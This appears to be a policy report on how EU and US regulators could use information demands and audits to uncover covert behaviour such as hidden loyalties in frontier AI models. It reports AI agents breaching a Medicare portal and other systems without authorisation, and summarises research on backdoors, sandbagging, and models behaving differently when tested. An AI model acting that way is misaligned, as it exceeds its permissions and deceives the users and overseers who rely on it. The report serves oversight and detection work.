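# Compulsory information powers and whistleblower channels in frontier AI oversight

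## Covert model behaviour and the powers that could reveal it

Compulsory information powers let a government legally require a company to hand over documents or equipment, answer questions, or allow entry to its premises. Tax authorities and competition regulators have long had these powers. Whistleblower channels are legal routes for employees to report wrongdoing to an official body, along with rules that forbid employers from punishing them for doing so. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have begun to apply both to companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general models at a given time.

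Most of what the public knows about a frontier model comes from its developer. Outsiders can question the finished model and study its replies, but the company keeps the records of how it was made. This arrangement is tolerable for many purposes, but it works poorly when the people in charge have decided to hide a fact that a regulator needs.

### How a developer makes and releases a frontier model

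A developer starts with one very large training run, in which software adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who holds the weights can run, examine and alter the model. After this first run, the model has broad knowledge but is hard to direct, because it continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant.

In post-training, which follows, staff give the model examples of good answers, people or other models rate its replies, and automatic rewards reinforce success at tasks such as programming. This stage determines the model's manner, what it refuses and whose instructions it puts first. It usually consists of many smaller runs by different teams, so a team can make a change that few colleagues ever look at.

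The company then tests the model, publishes some of the results and releases it. Some developers publish the weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, from an AI system, which is a product such as the chatbot. Developers also use their models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so a model can do harm before any customer has used it.

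### Hidden loyalties, and why they differ from accidents

Covert model behaviour is behaviour that a model shows only under some conditions and that someone conceals from users, regulators or most of the developer's own staff. One kind is a hidden loyalty, which serves a particular person or group without disclosing it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) calls this a "secret loyalty" and distinguishes it from an ordinary backdoor, which ties one fixed trigger to one fixed result. A loyalty in the broad sense can be triggered under flexible conditions, and its makers need not decide in advance what the model will do for its beneficiary. The model might slant a summary in one conversation and leave a risk out of a contract review in another, so there may be no single phrase or output to search for. Small models that Lamerton and Roger built with a narrow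 loyalty passed conversation-only audits when the auditors did not know whom the models favoured.

Much bad model behaviour is unintended. Training is imprecise, and developers regularly find that a model flatters users, cheats on tests or ignores an instruction. Developers and regulators have roughly the same interest in finding these accidents, so developers have reason to keep good logs, give testers access and tell them where to look.

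Concealment reverses all of those incentives. The people who know where the evidence is want nobody to find it, and they may also decide which questions the company answers and who answers them. So a government faces two kinds of developer. A cooperative developer can take part in a joint search, but the government has reason not to rely on a suspected developer's own account and needs some way to check it against another source. The line between the two isn't fixed, because a company can discover an honest accident and then hide it to avoid embarrassment.

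### What voluntary testing gives a government

Governments already examine some frontier models before public release, by agreement with their developers. In the United States, the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

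The access can be very good. Developers often supply CAISI with versions that have reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. An official with a court order might struggle to get as much technical help.

But the developer decides whether to sign and which version of the model to send. The version matters a good deal when looking for a hidden loyalty, because a special copy with the refusals trained out may not behave like the one on sale in the rare circumstances where the loyalty would show. The evaluators also measure capabilities that bear on national security, roughly how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands, and such a test can be accurate but reveal nothing about whose interests the model serves.

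The federal framework of 2026 has the same gap. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model is covered based on its advanced cyber capabilities, which agencies assess with a classified benchmark. Under the order, the section on this framework cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

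The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, said coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. It also said participants might face more probing questions about training data and about the results of deliberate attempts to make their models misbehave. The questions about training data would be the useful ones for detecting a covert loyalty, because the data may show where it came from, but the order does not oblige developers to answer them.

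Outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority for its lack of outside validation. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The testers' independence is also in question. By November the Commerce Department's centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,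 and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

A company can also withdraw access to its models if that access is voluntary. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

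On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It would be harder to hide anything in a company that kept these commitments, but the government would mostly depend on the company itself to learn whether it had kept them.

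### The Medicare portal breach

An Australian case from 2026 illustrates dependence on disclosure in practice, although it involved no hidden loyalty and the company eventually came forward.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software and the internet. OpenAI was running this one internally, without the typical safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed, then turned to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled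 in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

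Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. A taskforce would investigate whether the breach was illegal, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better. It also accepted that it should have told the government sooner after finding the breaches, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

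The email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed what its agent had done. A government that demanded a written answer in July would probably have received an honest but useless one, because the company didn't yet know, although a demand for the agent's logs might have revealed what had happened. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and Canberra did not. A duty to report, with a deadline and a penalty, could have shortened this delay. The government was responsible for a further nine days of delay after the email.

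In this case, the developer went back through its records and reported what it found. OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. The Reuters story included comments from unnamed OpenAI employees who had known for weeks.

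### The five parts of a power

A government that does not want to wait for someone to volunteer information needs the power to demand it. A European request for information and an American subpoena (an order to produce documents or testimony) can both be described in five parts, although they come from separate legal traditions and look very different on paper.

1. The trigger is whatever has to happen, or whatever an official has to suspect, before anyone can use the power. Some powers need a reported incident and others need only a general supervisory purpose. A trigger that demands specific evidence is awkward for covert behaviour, because the official wants the power in order to get that evidence.
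2. Then there is the question of whom the power binds. It may reach the developer only, or also the firms that build products on the model, the owner of the data centre, or individual employees. Thresholds of size and revenue belong here too.
3. The recipient must produce something: existing documents, written answers, a new report, use of the model, the weights, or entry to a building. Written answers contain what the company chooses to tell. Original records can contradict it.
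4. The penalty is what follows if the recipient refuses, stalls or lies. A fine may be large in absolute terms and still cost less than the truth would.
5. Court review covers whether a judge must approve the demand beforehand, whether the company can challenge it afterwards, and how long it can hold the material back while it does so.

Executive Order 14409 lacks most elements of this scheme. It has a trigger of sorts in the NSA director's determination, and it specifies what a developer would provide, which is up to 30 days of access. But developers are not required to take part and face no penalty for declining, so there is no demand for a court to review.

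### The example company

All of these powers are hardest to use when a developer's own leadership is hiding something. The following example is invented and is not based on any real company, executive or product.

The example company has trained a frontier model and sells it in Europe and the United States. Its chief executive has four engineers alter the model's post-training so that, in rare circumstances, the model covertly favours him. For example, a ministry might ask it to compare bids for a contract in which he has an interest, and receive an answer biased in his favour. The rest of the time the model is as good and as honest as its competitors, so customers have no reason to complain.

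Three traces remain inside the company: the data file that the engineers used for the alteration, a training record showing that this file went into the model now on sale, and a few messages between the chief executive and the engineers. The file alone might pass for one odd item among many, and the file and record together might still look like a mistake, but the messages show that the chief executive asked for the alteration.

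Suppose only five people at a company know about its model's covert behaviour, and the safety team, the lawyers and the staff who deal with regulators do not. The company could then send a false answer to an official question, signed by someone who sincerely believes it, and a penalty for knowingly lying would not apply to that person. The company could also sign every voluntary accord and submit the model for government testing, which would produce correct cyber results, without disclosing the covert behaviour.

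To obtain the three traces, an official must either name them or make a request broad enough to cover them, without knowing that they exist. The four engineers could tell the official exactly what to request, but all four took part, so any of them who reports the chief executive would also be admitting their own involvement.

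## What an investigator needs to see to find a hidden behaviour in a model

The example company's three traces are all in its internal records, but a government with any access to a developer usually starts with the finished model. Officials can test a model without first working out which files to ask for. Researchers have measured how well such testing works by staging audits, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

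*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an early and influential audit of this kind. The model had a concealed objective of getting high scores from the automated scoring used in its training, even where that scoring was mistaken. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could examine the weights and the training data as well as question the model. The fourth team, which could only send questions and read the replies, did not find the objective.

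Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they may have differed in skill as well as in access. The successful teams also had both weights and data, so the exercise can't show which mattered more. Later experiments separate the kinds of access better.

### Answers through an interface

With only a user account, an investigator can ask a model whether it has a hidden objective, stage a situation that might reveal one, or ask the same question twice with one detail changed. With the example company's model, an official could submit two bids for a contract, then resubmit them with the bidders' names swapped and check whether the model recommends the same company both times. This is a strong test if one of the names triggers the hidden behaviour.

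Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well questioning uncovers hidden behaviours in 56 models, all built from the same open model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, scepticism about AI regulation or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models had also been trained not to confess. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

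With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as raw text, outside the usual format of user and assistant. Public chatbots do not normally allow this, so an investigator offered "access through an interface" should ask for an interface that does. The scoring was also generous, because it allowed the agent ten guesses to get one right. A regulator who made that many accusations would not look very credible.

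Success rates varied widely between models. Using only conversation, the agent discovered in 60 of 64 runs that one model was withholding information out of a strong concern for animal welfare. For the group of models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles the example company's. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in plain conversation. The tool that exposed it made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the company name it lacked. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on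 one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, although neither version was in the hardest group.

The loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built were not exposed this way. Their models favoured a particular politician, and they varied how much the auditor knew. They tried five fixed questioning techniques and collected 30 replies for each technique on each model. No reply exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or even when the auditor knew the circumstances that triggered it. Replies exposed the loyalty only when the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, and at most 17% did so.

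Knowing whom the model served therefore helped more than knowing when it would act. Even a 17% rate is useful, since an auditor with the right name can ask a hundred times. But models with no trained loyalty sometimes give loyal-looking answers too. Before any loyalty was trained into it, the smallest model gave such answers in 70% of conversations with an automated auditor that had both the name and the circumstances. Lamerton and Roger dealt with this by trying other names. In one check on a trained model, the right politician's name brought out the behaviour in 18% of replies, compared with 4–8% for four others.

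An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary's name can in principle test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation. Lamerton and Roger consider this prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad search, because each combination might need 20 conversations. Testing 1,000 people and firms in 100 situations would take two million conversations. A government could perhaps pay for that, but it would be harder to list the right beneficiaries and situations. For the example company, the lists would have to include public procurement and a firm in which the chief executive may hold an undisclosed interest.

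### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often withhold the full version from customers. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observed that recent incidents in which AI systems hacked other companies left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice.

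However, nobody had trained those systems to conceal a loyalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) noted that investigators cannot count on finding a behaviour in a model's reasoning if a developer trained that behaviour in directly. The example company's model could slant its comparison of bids without mentioning the chief executive in its reasoning.

Ordinary training can also make the reasoning less trustworthy. If a developer's scoring takes the reasoning into account, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, even if that reasoning isn't what produces the answer. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discussed this exposure of reasoning to scoring, and a section heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* said it had happened "quite a lot".

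An investigator who wants to rely on a model's reasoning first needs to know how the developer trained it, and cannot learn that from the model. The developer may not have a clear picture of this itself. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic follow-up questions in writing and in staff interviews for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor.

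### Weights and internal activity

An investigator who has the model's weights can run it without the developer watching, train it further, and read its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. The investigator can also compare the weights with those on the company's servers to check that customers use the same model. In principle, the AI Act gives the Commission a way to get this kind of access.

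In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, access to a model's internal activity helped the investigating agent only sometimes. On the easiest group of models, five tools for reading or altering that activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with plain conversation. None of the five matched the best questioning tools overall.

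Part of the explanation is that the investigating agent often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had turned up. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts turned up a directly related clue, the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the same tool picked out concepts to do with AI governance and criticism of government. The agent followed them up and found the model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. A stronger investigator might get more out of the same evidence, so these figures are weak grounds for refusing a regulator the weights.

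Taylor and colleagues used human investigators in an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, with partners. A team of three or four people received the weights of five models and had to say which were sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on capability tests than they could). Two models were sandbagging and the other three were harmless, though two of the harmless ones had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could arouse suspicion.

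The team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and declared one of the two sandbaggers the only model fit for release. The probes correctly flagged sandbagging in one model but also raised false alarms, so the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

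In a further 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task can bring back an ability that a sandbagging model has been hiding, so a sudden jump in its score is a warning sign. This test exposed the sandbagger that the team had cleared, raising the team's estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But the team also lost confidence in its one correct accusation, and it finished with two of its five verdicts right, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Later analysis suggested that the team would probably have caught the other sandbagger if it had had time to run the same test on the right task, but by then the researchers knew the answers.

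This evidence comes from one team's work with five models, and it concerns sandbagging, which differs from a hidden loyalty. Sandbagging is easier to detect in one respect, because capability tests have correct answers and a recovered ability shows up as a higher score. An investigator looking for a hidden loyalty in a model's comparison of bids can't score it that way, because two honest officials may rank the same bids differently.

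Even better tools will not expose every hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant some behaviours that no feasible examination of the finished model will reveal. For certain simple kinds of model, this holds even when the investigator has full access to the weights.

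The theorem means that a regulator cannot certify a model as free of hidden behaviour just because an examination of it found none. Some planted behaviours are easier to find, and investigators found many in the experiments above. The theorem applies only to the model, which gives investigators a reason to look beyond it to ordinary evidence, such as the example company's data file, its training record and its engineers' memories. That evidence may be missing or false, because people can delete files or lie about them.

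### Earlier versions of the model

Developers usually save copies of a model as training proceeds. If investigators have the copies from before and after one stage of post-training, they can look for what that stage changed instead of searching for anything that might be wrong with the model.

Finding a hidden behaviour is much easier when an investigator can compare the model with the original it was trained from. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who had an AI agent compare a model's internal activity before and after a small additional training run. The agent inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompting. Taylor and colleagues barred investigators from trying to work out which original models their five models came from, because comparing performance with the originals would have been too informative.

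Some newer tools also work better with an earlier copy of the model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in plain language. The newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes tests by Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that oracles do much worse when investigators have no safe earlier model to build them from. In tests on two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines, an oracle built from either model tended to miss that model's fixation but detect the other's. Tests on 20 models with secret words showed the same pattern. An oracle built from the example company's current model might therefore miss the loyalty.

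The comparison works only if the "before" copy predates the engineers' change, and the investigator relies on the company to say which copy is which. Legitimate post-training also changes a model in many ways at once. Most of the encouraging evidence comes from models altered by one narrow training run, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely. The loyalty in the example company's model came from a narrow alteration, so the evidence should apply to it better than to most accidental behaviours. Even so, a difference between two copies shows that something changed, and perhaps on what subject, but not that anyone intended the result.

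### Training data

Training data can reveal a behaviour that never appears in testing, because an investigator can read the examples that taught it. In Lamerton and Roger's study, screening the data did far better than questioning the model. They drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it looked. Of the conversations with the top score, 5 of 7 were planted when planted conversations made up 12.5% of the training set, 3 of 5 when they made up 6.25%, and 1 of 3 when they made up 3.125%. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

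That is reasonable for a sample of 100, but it gets difficult at a frontier developer's scale. In each of the three samples, two innocent conversations also got the top score, a false-alarm rate of roughly 2%. Suppose, for illustration, that the example company's post-training data contains ten million conversations and that 5,000 of them come from the engineers' file. A random sample of 100 would contain none of those 5,000 about 95% of the time. The investigator would therefore have to screen all ten million, and a 2% false-alarm rate would mean flagging about 200,000 innocent conversations. The three samples are much too small to estimate the rate precisely, and a second, more careful pass would remove many of the false alarms, but the investigator would clearly still have work to do after obtaining the training data.

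The content of planted data also affects how easily an investigator can find it. The planted conversations in the study encouraged extreme acts on behalf of a politician, which any attentive reader would notice, but a file of slightly slanted bid comparisons would look dull. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers might craft data that gets past screening. Here too, an investigator who knew which firms the chief executive had an interest in could start by looking for those names.

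Finding the file would not prove that the company used it to train the model. Developers collect a lot of data that they never use, and the company could say that this file came from an abandoned experiment.

### Training records and staff's messages

A training record fills that gap, and messages can show who knew about the change and what they thought it was for. None of the experiments described here gave investigators a developer's messages or let them question its staff, so their success rates don't show how well these methods would work for a regulator. The evidence on that comes from real investigations, which are messier than experiments.

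Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a company's search of its own records can miss incidents even when the company wants to find them. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

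So the gap came to light because the company was preparing to show its records to an outsider, which supports outside access even when the developer is honest. The wider search was feasible only because internet access leaves recognisable marks, such as web addresses, whereas a hidden loyalty has no standard mark. The example company has 481 million transcripts, and if one of the four engineers named the file and the week it went into training, that would save an official more work than any of the auditing tools.

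### When a model recognises a test

If an investigator tests the example company's model thoroughly and finds nothing, the model may have no hidden loyalty. The tests may also have missed the circumstances that trigger the loyalty, or the model may have responded differently because it was being tested.

Volkswagen's diesel software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Nobody has to program such detection into a language model. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can show awareness of being evaluated and behave differently when they are. Tests often look artificial, with invented companies, tidy documents and an obvious opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

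A little arithmetic shows how much this weakens a clean result. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the model has a hidden loyalty, and *d* the chance that the tests would expose one if it were there. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and uses tests that would catch one a quarter of the time, which is slightly better than the average on Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest models. A clean result lowers the official's estimate to about 7.7%. If the model also recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, the detection rate *d* falls to one in eight and the estimate drops only to about 8.9%, so the official has learned very little. Nobody knows *d* for a real frontier model, because researchers can measure it only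 on models in which they planted the behaviour themselves.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a developer reports a good score on an alignment benchmark (a standard test of whether a model behaves as intended), it is hard to tell whether the score shows anything more than that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

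Investigators can make tests more realistic, for example by using genuine tender documents with the names changed. They can also read logs of what the model told real customers, where there was no test for it to detect. Those logs are company records containing customers' confidential business information, so getting them is as much a legal problem as a technical one.

A clean result needs far more support from other evidence than a damaging one, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. If the model repeatedly favours one firm when only the name changes, that is evidence of bias whether or not it recognised the test.

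### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its 2026 work with Anthropic, METR saw more than the public does. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part of the August report that deals with models acting against their developer's intentions.

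The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

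The internal version of Anthropic's report contained examples that the company had left out of the public one. These changed Jurkovic and colleagues' minds on one point, leading them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have reached that view. The examples came from a document that Anthropic had written itself and chosen to share, not from an inspection.

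METR published two more documents on 5 November, based on much wider access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the private report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

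These reviews make a good case for letting outsiders see internal material, but they are weaker evidence about a company that is hiding something. In its report, Anthropic claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a hidden loyalty, is low. The example company's safety team would make the same claim in good faith, so a reviewer would need material that had not passed through that team.

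### Access to the example company

The table applies each kind of access to the example company and assumes that the investigator starts without a name or a tip.

| Kind of access | What it could show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an interface | A recommendation that changes when only a bidder's name changes | Whether the investigator ever tries the right name; whether a bias is deliberate |
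| Written reasoning | A stated preference for the chief executive's interests, if the model writes one down | Everything, if the model gives slanted answers without mentioning him |
| Weights and internal activity | Unusual internal activity linked to procurement or particular firms; whether the tested model is the one on sale | Who caused it; whether a clean examination means anything |
| Earlier versions | The stage of post-training at which the answers about bids changed | Whether the earlier copy was clean; whether anyone intended the change |
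| Training data | The engineers' file, if someone picks it out among millions of ordinary examples | Whether the file went into the model on sale |
| Training records | The link between the file and the model on sale, and perhaps who started the run | Whether it was a mistake |
| Staff's messages and testimony | The chief executive's request and the names of the engineers who carried it out | How far the change affected the model's answers, which still takes testing |

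## European Union: demands for documents and information

The evidence that would prove intent at the example company is in ordinary records. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request records and other information from any provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, handles the requests. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office first used it three weeks later.

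### How a request works

The AI Office treats "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice and may use formal powers where those are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Article 91 also lets the office open a structured dialogue before it sends a request. A cooperative developer can use this dialogue to explain what records it keeps and what they are called, which helps the office write a better request, but a developer with something to hide learns what officials are interested in.

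The current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page allows the Commission to request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 oblige a provider to write, or any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission does not need an incident or a suspicion to make the request.

Requests for information can also start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. If the panel makes a "duly substantiated" request, the Commission may ask a provider for information that is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, but it can also refuse. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on loss of control of models and how far people can monitor them, according to the European Commission.

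The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum response period, so the Commission chooses the deadline each time.

The provider or its representative must then supply the information. For a company, this duty falls on the people authorised by law or by its statutes to represent it. At the example company, the chief executive is presumably one of these people. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company stays fully responsible for what they send.

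Article 91 applies only to the developer. The Commission cannot use it to question the developer's engineers individually, or to get logs from a firm that rents computers to the developer. The Commission does not need a judge's approval before making a request.

### The documents that a provider must write

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some openly licensed models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, so the example company's frontier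 model would almost certainly qualify.

Annexes to the AI Act list what the technical documentation must contain. Most large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that sets out how to meet the Act's duties and commits signatories to additional reports. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show compliance in another way.

| Document | What goes into it | Whether it would record the engineers' alteration |
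|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | Training methods, main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, type and origin of the data | Only if its authors knew of the alteration |
| Further technical documentation for models with systemic risk (Annex XI) | Evaluation results, adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | Only if its authors knew, though this is the closest match |
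| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Abilities, limits and how to integrate the model | Very unlikely |
| Copyright policy | How the company respects copyright | No |
| Public summary of training content | Main sources of data, in broad terms | No, because one small file would disappear in the totals |
| Safety and Security Framework (Code) | The company's general procedures for assessing and reducing systemic risk | No |
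| Model Report (Code) | How the company developed the model, how it should behave and rank instructions, and the risk assessment | No, but it would contain a false account of whom the model serves |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 55 and Code) | What harm occurred, why, and what the company did | Only after somebody noticed harm and traced it |

Fine-tuning, in the second row, is a form of post-training and covers what the engineers did. An honest and fully informed author would have to describe that work. But the safety team and the lawyers who write these documents do not know about it, so the documents would be wrong even though they were written in good faith.

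These documents still have some use to an investigator. In the Model Report, the company states in writing whose instructions take priority, and signatories of the Code must keep old versions of their technical documentation for years. If another source later reveals the alteration, officials can compare it with the company's dated false statement.

Outside groups also worry about the dependence on companies' own accounts. In November, The Future Society and two other organisations told EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, such as claims about computing use and evaluation results, and asked for more capacity to verify them (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Checking those claims would be a real improvement, but it would not reveal a hidden loyalty.

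### "Any additional information"

The Commission can also ask for training logs, data files and staff messages, which are not in the table, if it needs them to assess compliance. This power is the part of Article 91 that matters most for covert behaviour.

The need for the information must relate to a duty in the Act, and no article mentions hidden loyalties. Officials could cite the duty to assess systemic risks, which the Commission describes as including harmful manipulation and loss of control. But a model that tilts a few procurement decisions toward one man's firm is not obviously a risk on that scale. The documentation duty seems easier to use, because if a provider must describe its fine-tuning, officials can hardly check that description without the training records.

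EU courts have limited a similar power in competition law, where the Commission has sent companies questionnaires for decades. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled one of these questionnaires because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. Article 91 requires the Commission to state a purpose rather than a suspicion, so it has more discretion. But a demand for every message a company's staff sent in a year would invite the same complaint.

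In *Orkem* (1989), the court held that the Commission could make a company hand over existing documents even if they helped to prove an infringement, but could not force it to give answers that amounted to a confession. Judges seem likely to apply that rule to the AI Act. The example company would then have to produce the chief executive's messages on request, but could decline to answer "did your chief executive order this in order to favour himself?"

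### Fines for refusing or misleading

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission's *Article 101* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act. The same cap applies whether a provider breaks one of the Act's substantive rules, ignores a request under Article 91 or sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

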